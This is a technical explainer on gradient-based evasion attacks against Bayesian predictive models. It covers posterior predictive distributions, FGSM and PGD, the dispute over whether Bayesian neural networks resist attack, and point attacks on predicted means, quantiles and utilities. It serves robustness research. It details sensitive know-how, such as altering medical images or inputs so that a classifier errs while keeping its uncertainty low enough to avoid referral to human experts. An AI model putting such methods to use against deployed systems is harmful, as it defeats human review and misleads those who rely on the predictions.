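# Gradient-based evasion attacks on Bayesian predictive models: point predictions and the full posterior predictive distribution

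## Bayesian prediction and attacks on a model's inputs

A Bayesian predictive model gives a probability distribution over possible outcomes. It averages over all parameter values that are plausible given the training data, so the spread of the distribution reflects both noise in the outcome and gaps in the data. An evasion attack is a small, deliberate change to a trained model's input, made to alter its output. Most research on these attacks has studied models that use a single set of parameter values, and some researchers have held that Bayesian models are inherently resistant to attack. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) presents general gradient-based attacks on Bayesian models that either shift one expected value, such as the predicted mean, or reshape the whole predictive distribution.

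### The posterior predictive distribution

Write γ for the model's unknown parameters. Before any data arrive, the prior π(γ) expresses how plausible each value of γ is. The likelihood π(y|x,γ) is the probability of outcome y for input x if γ were the true value. Bayes' rule combines the two with the training data D, a set of inputs and their observed outcomes, to give the posterior:

π(γ|D) = π(D|γ) π(γ) / π(D)

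A value of γ gains weight in proportion to the probability it gave to the outcomes that in fact occurred. The posterior predictive distribution (PPD) for a new input x is then

π(y|x,D) = ∫ π(y|x,γ) π(γ|D) dγ

Each value of γ defines a candidate model with its own prediction, and the integral averages these predictions, weighted by the posterior. Conventional training keeps only one candidate. The posterior is fixed after training, so an evasion attacker who changes x can affect the average only through the candidates' predictions.

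Linear regression with known noise is the simplest case in which every piece has a formula. The outcome is y = xᵀβ plus normal noise of variance σ², and the only unknown is the coefficient vector β. Give β a normal prior with mean μ₀ and precision matrix Λ₀ (precision is the inverse of covariance). If X holds the training inputs as rows and Y the training outcomes, the posterior is again normal, with

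Λ_n = Λ₀ + XᵀX/σ² and μ_n = Λ_n⁻¹(Λ₀μ₀ + XᵀY/σ²)

and the PPD for a new x is normal too:

mean x·μ_n, variance σ² + xᵀΛ_n⁻¹x

(Λ_n is the posterior precision, as the supplement and the inverse in the variance formula show, although Arce and colleagues once call it the posterior covariance in their main text.) When the noise variance is unknown and has the usual conjugate prior, the PPD becomes a Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails.

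### Noise and ignorance

The first term of that variance, σ², is aleatoric uncertainty, the scatter in the outcome that would remain even if β were known exactly. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing β. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes the epistemic part as reducible and repeats the example of a weather forecaster. She may be quite certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or she may put it at 20% but be very unsure of that figure for lack of data.

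Only the epistemic term contains x. In the linear model, this term depends on the input values and on the posterior variances and covariances of the coefficients, but not on the noise variance (*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, 2023). It grows as x moves in directions that the training inputs cover sparsely.

An attacker can inflate the model's uncertainty much more when there are few training points. Take two independent inputs of variance 1, noise variance 1 and a standard normal prior on each coefficient, as in the synthetic test of Arce and colleagues. With n training points, Λ_n is close to n + 1 times the identity matrix, and the epistemic variance is roughly (x₁² + x₂²)/(n + 1). With ten training points, moving the input from (1, 1) to (2, 2) raises the epistemic variance from 0.18 to 0.73 and the total variance from 1.18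 to 1.73. With 700 training points, the same move raises the total variance only from 1.003 to 1.011.

This division holds only because the noise is constant. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) uses the same split for linear regression, but its baselines also include a model in which a second random function sets the noise variance at each input. In that model the aleatoric term also varies with x, so an attacker can change both terms. An attacker can also change both for classifiers, because their class probabilities vary with the input under every candidate model.

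### When the posterior has no formula

Linear regression is unusual in that its posterior can be computed exactly. The denominator π(D) in Bayes' rule is an integral over all parameter values, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network with thousands or millions of weights. Practitioners therefore approximate the posterior, mostly in one of two ways.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) takes a random walk through parameter space that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The walk needs only ratios of posterior values, so π(D) cancels. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the parameters as the position of a particle and the posterior as an energy landscape, gives the particle a random momentum, and simulates its path to propose the next move (*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2025). An accept-reject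 step then corrects for errors in the simulation. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, describe HMC as the "gold standard" for Bayesian neural networks but put its practical limit at a few hundred thousand parameters. Sampling has since been applied to larger networks. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, list a sampled image classifier with 73 million parameters and argue that in large networks the drawbacks of the strict accept-reject correction outweigh its benefits.

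Variational inference (VI) replaces sampling with optimisation: it picks, from a family of simple distributions, the one closest to the posterior. Closeness here means a small KL divergence, defined for two distributions p and q as

KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)] dy

The divergence is zero when p and q coincide and positive otherwise, and it becomes large when q gives almost no probability to outcomes that are common under p. For two normal distributions it has a closed form:

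KL = ½ log(σ_q²/σ_p²) + [σ_p² + (μ_p − μ_q)²]/(2σ_q²) − ½

The KL divergence is not symmetric. If p and q are normal distributions with the same mean and variances of 1 and 4, KL(p‖q) is 0.32 and KL(q‖p) is 0.81. Anyone who uses KL divergence to steer one distribution towards another must therefore choose a direction, and the choice affects the result.

In VI, the fitted distribution q is the first argument of the KL divergence. Minimising KL(q‖posterior) is equivalent to maximising the average log-likelihood of the data under q minus KL(q‖prior), which doesn't require computing π(D). This direction of the divergence penalises q for placing probability where the posterior is low, but hardly at all for missing part of the posterior, so the fit is often too narrow. VI scales well to large networks but, as Feng and colleagues note, it is guaranteed to reach the true posterior only if the simple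 family contains it and the optimisation problem is convex.

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a distribution over its weights where an ordinary network has one fixed set. To predict, a program draws S sets of weights θ₁, …, θ_S from the posterior, or from its approximation, runs the input through each of the S networks, and averages the outputs:

π(y|x,D) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ π(y|x,θₛ)

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) used 30 such passes per image in a medical classifier and found that the quality of the posterior approximation affected the resulting uncertainty at least as much as the choice of uncertainty measure did. An attack on a BNN therefore targets one particular approximation of its PPD, and an attack that succeeds against a network under VI may not succeed against the same network under HMC.

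### Predictive entropy

Variance makes little sense for class labels, which have no order, so the usual measure for a classifier is predictive entropy, the entropy of the PPD. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) describes it as the most widely accepted measure. Predictive entropy is H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k, where p_k is the probability of class k. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) explains that variance and entropy are both the loss a forecaster expects when acting on the PPD, with variance corresponding to squared error and entropy to logarithmic loss.

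Predictive entropy splits much as the regression variance did. With p now standing for the class probabilities of one sampled network, and E for the average over the posterior,

H(E[p]) = E[H(p)] + I(y;γ)

The first term on the right is the expected data uncertainty, which is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. The second is the mutual information between outcome and parameters, which measures how much the networks disagree. If every sampled network gives two classes 50% each, the predictive entropy is 0.69 (in natural logarithms), and all of it is data uncertainty. If instead half the networks give 99% to the first class and half give 99% to the second, the average prediction and the predictive entropy are still 50–50 and 0.69, but each network's prediction has an entropy of only 0.06, and the remaining 0.64 is disagreement. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic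 Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) notes that the mutual information also equals the average KL divergence from the individual networks' predictions to their mean.

Researchers dispute whether these terms should be called aleatoric and epistemic. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, found incoherencies in both measures and questioned whether the two uncertainties simply add up. Bickford Smith and colleagues make the more practical objection that, with finite data, the expected data uncertainty only estimates the entropy that would remain after unlimited data, and the estimate can be far off. The equation itself is exact, and an attack on the total entropy does not depend on how the dispute is resolved.

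### What the attacker may change and know

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides attacks by the stage at which they happen. Poisoning corrupts a model during training, for example by altering its training data. Evasion modifies the inputs to a trained model.

The perturbation budget ε limits how far the attacker can move the input x. The altered input x′ must satisfy ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε in some norm. An L∞ (max-norm) budget caps the change to each input value, an L2 budget caps the straight-line distance between x and x′, and an L1 budget caps the sum of the absolute changes. Budgets in different norms are not comparable. On an image of 784 pixels, a max-norm budget of 0.1 permits a change with an L2 length of up to 0.1 × √784 = 2.8.

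Attackers are also limited by what they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, which for a Bayesian model means the likelihood, the prior and the posterior. A gray-box attacker knows part of it, perhaps the architecture but not the training data, and a black-box attacker can do little more than submit queries. White-box access is a strong assumption, but the main reason to study it, as NIST notes, is that it tests a system against the worst case.

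With white-box access the attacker can compute how the loss L, a measure of the prediction's error, changes with each input value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every input value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

They explain FGSM's success by starting from a linear model with weights w. The max-norm perturbation of size ε that increases this model's output most is ε · sign(w), which raises it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This increase grows with the number of inputs, although no input changes by more than ε. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, FGSM made one type of neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

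Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α, and after each one the projection Π returns the input to the nearest point within the budget:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))]

An attacker who wants a specific output, not just any error, computes the loss against that output and subtracts the gradient step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

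### Who gains

Diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness, is a standard test case for Bayesian classifiers. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) evaluates a procedure in which the model grades most eye photographs and refers those with the most uncertain predictions to an expert. This procedure is a form of selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its reported uncertainty is below a threshold.

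The motive to tamper with such images is financial. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) point out that payments to American hospitals and doctors often depend on the recorded diagnosis, and they expected insurers to start requiring confirmation by algorithm. A provider able to alter the image could then influence the payment. Their PGD attacks succeeded against classifiers for retinopathy, collapsed lung and melanoma, in both white-box and black-box settings. Those classifiers were ordinary networks with no referral step. If a system refers uncertain cases to an expert, the attacker must change the diagnosis and also keep the uncertainty low enough to avoid referral.

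The second setting already occurs in practice. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that trick people into giving up passwords. The detector combines several models and sends the pages it marks as uncertain to human analysts. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such pages. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing any gradients.

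## Why Bayesian models were tested less, and whether they resist attack

Research on evasion attacks has focused on classifiers with fixed weights. Arce and colleagues describe the weaknesses of Bayesian models as much less explored and "still under foundational debates".

Bayesian models were tested less partly because researchers preferred to study classification. An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes. A regression model returns a number, which shifts a little with almost any change to the input, so the researcher must decide how large a shift counts as success. Arce and colleagues think this lack of a decision boundary is the most likely reason regression received less attention. The neglect probably hurts Bayesian work more than most, because posteriors most often have a formula in regression, and attacks are easiest to check there.

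Computation is another obstacle. For an ordinary network, one backward pass gives the exact gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a Bayesian model, the gradient depends on an average over the posterior, so the attacker usually has to estimate it from sampled parameter values. With 100 sampled networks, every attack step requires 100 gradient computations, and a careless estimate can also be biased. Bayesian neural networks are also hard to train. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti, 2020) left out CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, because networks trained with HMC or a common form of VI did not reach good accuracy on it.

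Many researchers also believed that attacks would find few weaknesses in Bayesian models. An adversarial input presumably lies away from the training data, where a Bayesian model should report high uncertainty. Feng and colleagues cite four papers from 2021 that treated the inherent robustness of BNNs as a "well-known" fact and built on it.

### Early attacks on Gaussian processes

The first tests, on Gaussian processes, partly supported this belief. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model that places a distribution directly over functions. Its outputs at any set of inputs are jointly normal, and a kernel K(x, x′) sets the covariance between the outputs at x and x′. In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) attacked Gaussian processes and found that the models' uncertainty reflected the perturbations. Even untuned uncertainty thresholds rejected adversarial inputs in many scenarios.

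A year later, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, targeted a Gaussian process classifier's uncertainty as well as its prediction. They searched for the smallest change to the input, in the L2 norm, that made the classifier more than 95% confident in the wrong class without raising its uncertainty. The search succeeded every time on five two-class tasks (spam filtering, two pairs of digits and two pairs of clothing items), although the confidence often stopped just short of the 95% target, at about 94.8%.

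Grosse and colleagues attacked Gaussian processes because a BNN's uncertainty changes too abruptly with the input for this kind of search. But the examples they made also worked on a BNN, which misclassified many of them with high confidence and low uncertainty. Examples made against an ordinary network did not have this effect, and the BNN was generally more confident where it was right. They concluded that confidence and uncertainty cannot serve as a defence. Their tasks were very small, with 750 training samples for the Gaussian process, so larger networks might behave differently.

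### The theoretical case for protection

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) gave the belief a mathematical basis. Its argument starts from the shape of the data. An image of a handwritten digit may have 784 pixels, but setting those pixels at random almost never produces something that looks like a digit. Images of digits form a surface of far fewer dimensions inside the space of all possible inputs. A change to an image can move it along this surface, such as slanting a 7 a little more, or at right angles to it, such as brightening a corner pixel that is black in practically every training image.

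A network that fits the truth perfectly everywhere on the surface has zero error there, so moving along the surface cannot raise its error, and any damaging direction must lead off the surface. No such direction would exist if the data filled the whole input space, but they usually don't, and they don't constrain what the network does off the surface. Even a perfect network can therefore have an arbitrarily steep slope there, which would explain why very accurate classifiers still have adversarial examples.

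The Bayesian average enters at this point. An infinitely wide network can represent any smooth function. For every perfect network whose output has slope v at right angles to the surface, there is therefore another perfect network with slope −v. Both fit the data equally well. If the prior favours neither, the posterior should weight them equally and their slopes should cancel. Carbone and colleagues conclude that, with infinite width and unlimited data,

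E[∇ₓL(x, γ)] = 0

where the average is over the posterior. An attacker who follows this gradient has no direction to follow, even though every sampled network may be easy to attack on its own.

The last step has a hole. That every network has an opposite partner does not guarantee that the two groups carry equal posterior probability. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, themselves call the 2020 result a conjecture, and they prove a version of it by another route. (The journal version appeared online in April 2024.) An infinitely wide BNN with independent normal priors on its weights is a Gaussian process, and the mean prediction of a trained Gaussian process is a weighted sum of kernel terms:

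m(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

The weights aᵢ depend only on the training data. Suppose all the data lie on a flat surface through the origin, and let v be a direction at right angles to it, so that v·xᵢ = 0 for every training input. If the kernel depends on the dot product, K(x, xᵢ) = g(x·xᵢ), then the slope of each term in the direction v is

g′(x·xᵢ)(v·xᵢ) = 0

and so the slope of the whole sum is zero. For kernels that depend on the distance between inputs, the same holds at any x on the surface. This proof needs no unlimited data. It also concerns the slope of the output and not that of the loss, which is an improvement, because at a perfect fit a smooth loss such as squared error is at its minimum and has zero gradient for every network, Bayesian or not.

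The zero slope along the direction v also follows from symmetry. The data contain no information about v, so the model's prediction is the same after a step of +v from the surface as after a step of −v. A smooth function with this symmetry has zero slope at its midpoint.

### What the theorem leaves open

A zero slope at the midpoint does not make a function flat. Bayesian linear regression shows the difference exactly. Take two inputs, noise variance 1 and a standard normal prior on each coefficient, and suppose that x₂ is zero in all 99 training points while x₁ has variance 1. The data then say nothing about the second coefficient, and its posterior is simply its prior, with mean 0 and variance 1. The predicted mean does not respond to x₂ at all, as the theorem requires. The predictive variance is roughly

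1 + x₁²/100 + x₂²

Moving the input from (1, 0) to (1, 1) raises the variance from 1.01 to 2.01 without changing the mean. The slope of the variance in x₂ is zero at the starting point, so a single gradient step from there cannot raise the variance by changing x₂. An attack that starts from a random nearby point has a nonzero slope and can follow it to increase the variance. The effect also depends on the prior. If the second coefficient had a prior mean of 0.5, the predicted mean would rise by 0.5 for every unit of x₂.

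Bortolussi and colleagues state several limits of their result. The perpendicular slopes average to zero, but their variance is generally not zero. Exact cancellation needs a flat data surface, although they expect approximate cancellation on curved ones. The result holds for the true posterior, not for approximations such as VI, and it covers only gradient-based attacks. Carbone and colleagues add that no rigorous test can measure how near a given network is to the limit. They also note that FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient with a meaningful sign can still produce an effective attack.

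Slopes along the data surface do not vanish either. Bortolussi and colleagues measured slopes along and perpendicular to the surface in an artificial regression problem with two inputs, where the data lay on the line x₁ = x₂. For a BNN with 512 hidden neurons, sampled with HMC, the average slope along the line was 1.20, against 1.53 for an ordinary network of the same size. The average perpendicular slope was 0.013 for the BNN and 0.123 for the ordinary network. An attacker who wants to move the predicted mean to a chosen number, and doesn't care whether the prediction is wrong for the altered input, can therefore move the input along the line.

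### Tests in which gradients failed

Carbone and colleagues tested BNNs on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, with a max-norm budget of 0.1, 15 PGD steps and 250 posterior samples per image. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly after the attack. Under PGD, it was 97.0% for HMC and 93.8% for mean-field VI, which treats all weights as independent.

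Carbone and colleagues also tried an attack that randomly adds or subtracts the maximum allowed perturbation at each pixel, without computing gradients. It reduced the HMC network's robust accuracy to 85.0%, and it did more damage than PGD there and in two of the other three combinations of dataset and inference method. They took this as confirmation that the gradients had vanished.

The same numbers also support a less favourable reading. Robustness to attack covers every perturbation within the budget, so the strongest attack tried sets an upper limit on it. At least 15% of the images had damaging perturbations within the budget, and PGD missed most of them. Security researchers call this gradient masking, where the gradients give the attacker no useful direction even though adversarial inputs exist nearby.

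Yuan and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2020 theorem, looked for such inputs without relying on the BNN's gradients. Their most successful method on MNIST was a genetic algorithm. It draws a population of random perturbations within the budget, scores each by the loss it causes, keeps the winners of random pairings, combines and mutates them, and repeats. Against HMC networks on MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, it was up to 40% more effective than PGD. On Fashion-MNIST, which has images of clothing instead of digits, it was up to 30% more effective.

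Two further attacks help explain the result. One estimated the gradient by querying the BNN at slightly shifted inputs, and did about as well as PGD against HMC. The other trained an ordinary network to imitate the BNN's predictions, then attacked that network. It did considerably better than PGD, even though it didn't query the BNN while searching for adversarial inputs. The BNN therefore shared some weaknesses with an ordinary network, and following the BNN's own gradients did not find them.

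Protection also depended on how the networks approximated the posterior. On MNIST, robust accuracy under PGD was about 95% for HMC but about 10%, the level of random guessing, for a method that fits a normal distribution to the weights visited during ordinary training. Yuan and colleagues considered this consistent with the theorem, since gradients should cancel less completely under cruder approximations. They also noted that the HMC networks remained considerably more robust than ordinary networks even under the genetic algorithm. However, their PGD attack ran for only five steps, and the genetic algorithm, which searches 784 dimensions without gradients, doesn't give a strong upper bound on robustness.

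### The loss of the average and the average loss

Carbone and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss for each sampled network and averaged these gradients, which attacks the networks' average loss. But a BNN classifies by averaging the networks' probabilities, so an attacker who wants to change its prediction should increase the loss computed from those averaged probabilities.

Let pₛ be the probability that network s gives to the correct class, with S networks in all. The two quantities are

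average loss: (1/S) Σₛ (−log pₛ)

loss of the average: −log[(1/S) Σₛ pₛ]

Because −log is a convex function, the average loss is always at least as large as the loss of the average (Jensen's inequality). It can therefore be high while the averaged prediction is still correct. The gradients differ as well. Write gₛ = −∇pₛ/pₛ for the gradient of network s's own loss. The average loss has gradient (1/S) Σₛ gₛ, with equal weight on every network. The loss of the average has gradient

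Σₛ wₛ gₛ, with wₛ = pₛ / Σᵣ pᵣ

so each network counts in proportion to the probability it still gives to the correct class. Networks that the attacker has already fooled count for little, which is sensible, because fooling them further barely moves the average.

Even with only two networks, the gradient of the average loss can point in the opposite direction to the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction. Suppose the networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct class. The averaged probability is 0.5, so the loss of the average is 0.69, while the average loss is 1.20. Suppose also that the input is a single number x, and that raising x changes the first probability at a rate of −0.3 and the second at a rate of +0.1. The averaged probability then falls at a rate of 0.1, so the attacker should raise x. The networks' own loss gradients are 0.3/0.9 = 0.33 and −0.1/0.1 =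 −1, which average to −0.33, so an attacker who followed the gradient of the average loss would lower x.

| Attack | Gradient | FGSM moves x |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | (0.33 − 1)/2 = −0.33 | down, which helps the defender |
| Loss of the average | 0.9 × 0.33 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 | up, which helps the attacker |

The second network, which is already wrong, dominates the average loss because it gives the correct class a small probability, where the logarithm is steep. For this reason, Feng and colleagues call the averaged gradient the weaker attack for convex losses.

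### The re-evaluation by Feng and colleagues

Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind the robustness claims. They found the averaged gradients and two other faults in the code of Carbone and colleagues and of Bortolussi and colleagues.

One error was applying the softmax twice. The softmax function turns a network's raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. Standard attack software takes logits as input and applies the softmax itself, but a BNN already outputs probabilities. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 for the correct class into 0.23, and a probability of 0 into something between 0.085 and 0.091. The loss then ranges only from 1.46 to 2.46, instead of from zero to infinity, so it barely distinguishes a confident correct answer from a confident wrong one.

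The other fault was numerical. The networks produced very large logits, which caused overflow and gradients of exactly zero for a large fraction of the images. Even if the largest logit exceeds each of the other nine by only 20, 32-bit arithmetic rounds that class's probability to exactly 1, and a small change to the image then does not change the computed loss. Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the altered images on the original network.

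After these corrections, robust accuracy on MNIST under 40-step PGD fell from the original 97.0% to 2.19% for the HMC network, and from 93.8% to 0.07% for mean-field VI. FGSM was less effective, leaving robust accuracy at 11.6% for HMC and 51.5% for VI.

The corrections explain only part of the drop, because Feng and colleagues also used a budget of 0.3, the usual one for MNIST, and 40 PGD steps, while the original tests used a budget of 0.1 and 15 steps. Two other cases show the effect of the corrections more clearly because the budget stayed the same. Feng and colleagues found the same doubled softmax and averaged gradients in the code of a 2021 paper on certified training for BNNs. At a budget of 0.1, robust accuracy for HMC on Fashion-MNIST was 40% with these errors, and they put it at around 6% without them. They also re-tested a BNN that Zhang and colleagues had proposed in 2021 as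 especially robust. Its original evaluation computed each gradient on a single randomly drawn network and used a step size tens of thousands of times the budget or more. With a corrected attack at a budget of 0.3, robust accuracy under FGSM fell from 25.3% to 8.6%.

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with four inference methods and compared them with ordinary networks of the same architecture. One method, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random neurons at prediction time and treats the resulting networks as posterior samples. Function-space VI compares distributions over the network's outputs, whereas mean-field VI compares distributions over its weights. The table gives robust accuracy under 40-step PGD, in per cent.

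| Network | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.57 | 6.73 | not trained |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.52 | 5.37 | 4.23 |
| Mean-field VI | 0.64 | 5.50 | 5.25 |
| Function-space VI | 0.60 | 5.45 | 5.18 |
| Ordinary network | 1.10 | 8.02 | 4.74 |

The first two columns are for a small convolutional network and the third is for ResNet-18, a larger standard one. All the networks classified more than 92% of unaltered images correctly, and none kept as much as 10% under attack. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST the ordinary network even did slightly better than the Bayesian ones. Budgets this large break almost any undefended network, so they could hide a Bayesian advantage against weaker attacks. Feng and colleagues therefore also varied the budget downwards. At small budgets robust accuracy depended heavily on training settings and random seeds,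 but they saw no marked advantage for BNNs there either. (Their attacks on the networks' uncertainty are a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

### How the theorem and the re-evaluation can both stand

Feng and colleagues call the theoretical considerations correct but object that the theory does not seem to support what the experiments were claimed to show.

The theorem applies to an infinitely wide network with an exact posterior and a starting point exactly on the data surface. Feng and colleagues trained HMC networks with about 100,000 parameters and drew 100 posterior samples after discarding the first 100. So short a run is arguably far from the exact posterior, and they leave open whether larger networks under HMC would do better. But people can only use finite, approximate networks, and the theorem gives no guarantee for those. Even in the infinite-width limit, it rules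 out a useful gradient only at the starting point. Adversarial inputs may still exist elsewhere within the budget, and an attacker can look for them from random starting points, through an imitation network or without gradients.

One result still seems to conflict with the re-evaluation. In their extended paper, Bortolussi and colleagues report new, lower figures for MNIST at a budget of 0.1. Under PGD, robust accuracy was 86.4% for HMC, 50.8% for VI and 33.4% for an ordinary network. This is the order one would expect from the theorem, and the budget is smaller than the one Feng and colleagues used on MNIST. However, Bortolussi and colleagues still define the attack as averaging the networks' gradients. This weakens the attack only against the Bayesian networks, so the gap probably overstates their advantage. Measuring by how much would require repeating the test with the loss of the average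 prediction.

Researchers in 2025 no longer relied on Bayesian models to resist attack without added defences. Arce and colleagues cite the re-evaluation as showing that Bayesian methods do not guarantee resistance. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) reports that a posterior designed to withstand attacks consistently improves robustness in Bayesian linear regression, and *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) fits a neural network's posterior to inputs altered by a modelled attacker.

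### How to test a Bayesian model

Feng and colleagues used the errors they had found to recommend how later evaluations should be done. They advised attacking the loss of the averaged prediction and checking that the software applies the softmax only once. They also advised keeping normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal signals, fixed during the test, and leaving random components such as dropout switched on, because they are part of how the model predicts.

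The tester should also check that the gradients never shrink to zero during an attack on accuracy. If the attack fails, repeating it with a larger budget is a useful check. A large enough change to the image will defeat any classifier, so continued failure suggests masked gradients. In that case, Feng and colleagues recommend attacking an ordinary network built from the posterior's parameters, or a few fixed samples from the posterior. If PGD still fails, they suggest AutoAttack, a standard collection of stronger attacks.

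Their last recommendation is to design the attack for how the model will be used. If a system acts on both the label and the reported uncertainty, an attack on label accuracy leaves the uncertainty untested.

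## Attacks on a point prediction

In Arce and colleagues' point attack, the attacker picks a target number and changes the input to bring one expected value under the posterior predictive distribution, such as the predicted mean, as close to that target as possible.

### The attacker's problem

Let g(x, y) be any quantity computed from the input and the outcome. At an altered input x′, its expected value under the PPD is

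μ(x′) = E[g(x′, y)]

(This μ is a function of the input, whereas μ_n is still the posterior mean of the regression coefficients.) The attacker picks a target G* and solves

minimise J(x′) = ‖μ(x′) − G*‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

If g returns a vector, the attacker aims at several expected values at once. The true outcome does not appear in the problem, so the attacker doesn't need to know it.

Almost the same problem had already come up in time-series forecasting. In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) attacked neural networks that predict a distribution over future values, such as stock prices. They perturbed the input, within a norm limit, to drive the expected value of a chosen statistic towards a target. Their networks have one fixed set of weights, so there is no posterior to average over. Their "Bayesian setting"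 refers to conditioning the forecast on a statement about the future, for instance that the tenth value will be at least 3. Arce and colleagues add the average over the posterior and let g depend on the input as well as the outcome.

### What the attacker can target

If g(x, y) = y, the attack targets the predicted mean. If g(x, y) is 1 when y exceeds a threshold c and 0 otherwise, the attack targets the probability that y exceeds c. For a normal PPD with mean m and standard deviation s, that probability is Φ((m − c)/s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The attacker can raise it by increasing m or, when m is below c, by increasing s.

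The function g can also be a utility. Arce and colleagues imagine a winery that reports 11 chemical measurements to a rating agency, whose model predicts the wine's quality y. They set the value of a bottle at exp(y²/100) minus a production cost, so each extra point of quality is worth more than the last. The winery slightly alters the measurements it reports to raise the expected value that the agency computes.

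People act on expected utilities, so an attacker can change a decision by shifting them. *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (Naveiro, 2021) considers a company that pays 100 to place an advertisement on a web page and earns 0.95 per visitor who sees it. The company's model predicts about 80 visitors, an expected loss of 24, so the company should not place the advertisement. In the simulation, an insider adds a few fake visits to the last 20 time steps, which raises the predicted mean above the break-even point of about 105. The fake visits also update the model, so this is partly a poisoning attack. Naveiro searched for the attack with simulated annealing, which needs no gradients because it tries random changes and sometimes accepts a worse one.

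Naveiro also questioned the norm budget. Small changes all in the same direction can look like a structural break in a time series, and a company that monitors its forecasts may notice. In a second example using a supermarket's sales data, the attack with the smallest L2 change set off the monitor. An attack designed to keep the altered data plausible under the model achieved the same goal without setting it off.

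With more than two possible actions, the attacker needs a target for each rival action. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) defines the gap for each rival action as its utility minus the utility of the action the attacker wants. The decision maker picks the attacker's action if every expected gap is negative, so the attacker sets the target for each gap to −γ, for some positive margin γ. Once J is below γ², every expected gap is less than γ away from −γ and so is negative. The paper uses this method to poison training data, but the gaps can also serve as g in a point attack when the utility depends on the outcome y. The objective is stricter than the attacker's goal, since it penalises a gap of −3γ even though such a gap favours the wanted action more.

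### Quantiles and entropies

Arce and colleagues also list quantiles and entropies among the quantities that a point attack can target, but neither is the expected value of a fixed g. The expected value of a fixed g under a mixture of two distributions is the same mixture of the two expected values. Quantiles and entropies lack this property. If a mixture puts 60% of its weight on a distribution concentrated near 0 and 40% on one concentrated near 10, its median is near 0, while the weighted average of the two medians is about 4. Averaging confident predictions that disagree gives a prediction whose entropy is higher than the average of their entropies.

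*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) gives the mean and a quantile as examples of what a forecaster may have to report. For a continuous PPD with positive density, the τ-quantile equals q exactly when the probability of y ≤ q is τ. To target a τ-quantile of q, the attacker can therefore set g to 1 when y ≤ q and 0 otherwise, choose G* = τ, and run the point attack unchanged.

Naveiro's supermarket example shows why someone might do this. The supermarket should stock one more unit as long as the expected profit from selling it exceeds the expected loss from disposing of it cheaply. The best stock level is therefore a quantile of predicted demand, and the prices determine which quantile. Naveiro's attack lowered the best stock level from 136 to 116 units. An attacker using the indicator version would try to make the predicted probability that demand is at most 116 match the quantile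 level set by the prices.

This version measures the distance from the target in probability rather than in units of y, so when the target is out of reach, it may settle on a different input than a version that uses units of y. Working in units of y requires the gradient of the quantile. *End-to-End Learning of Correlated Operating Reserve Requirements in Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch* (2026), a paper about electricity grids, derives this gradient as minus the gradient of the cumulative probability at the quantile, divided by the density there. The attacker would have to estimate this ratio, and dividing one sample average by another generally gives a biased estimate.

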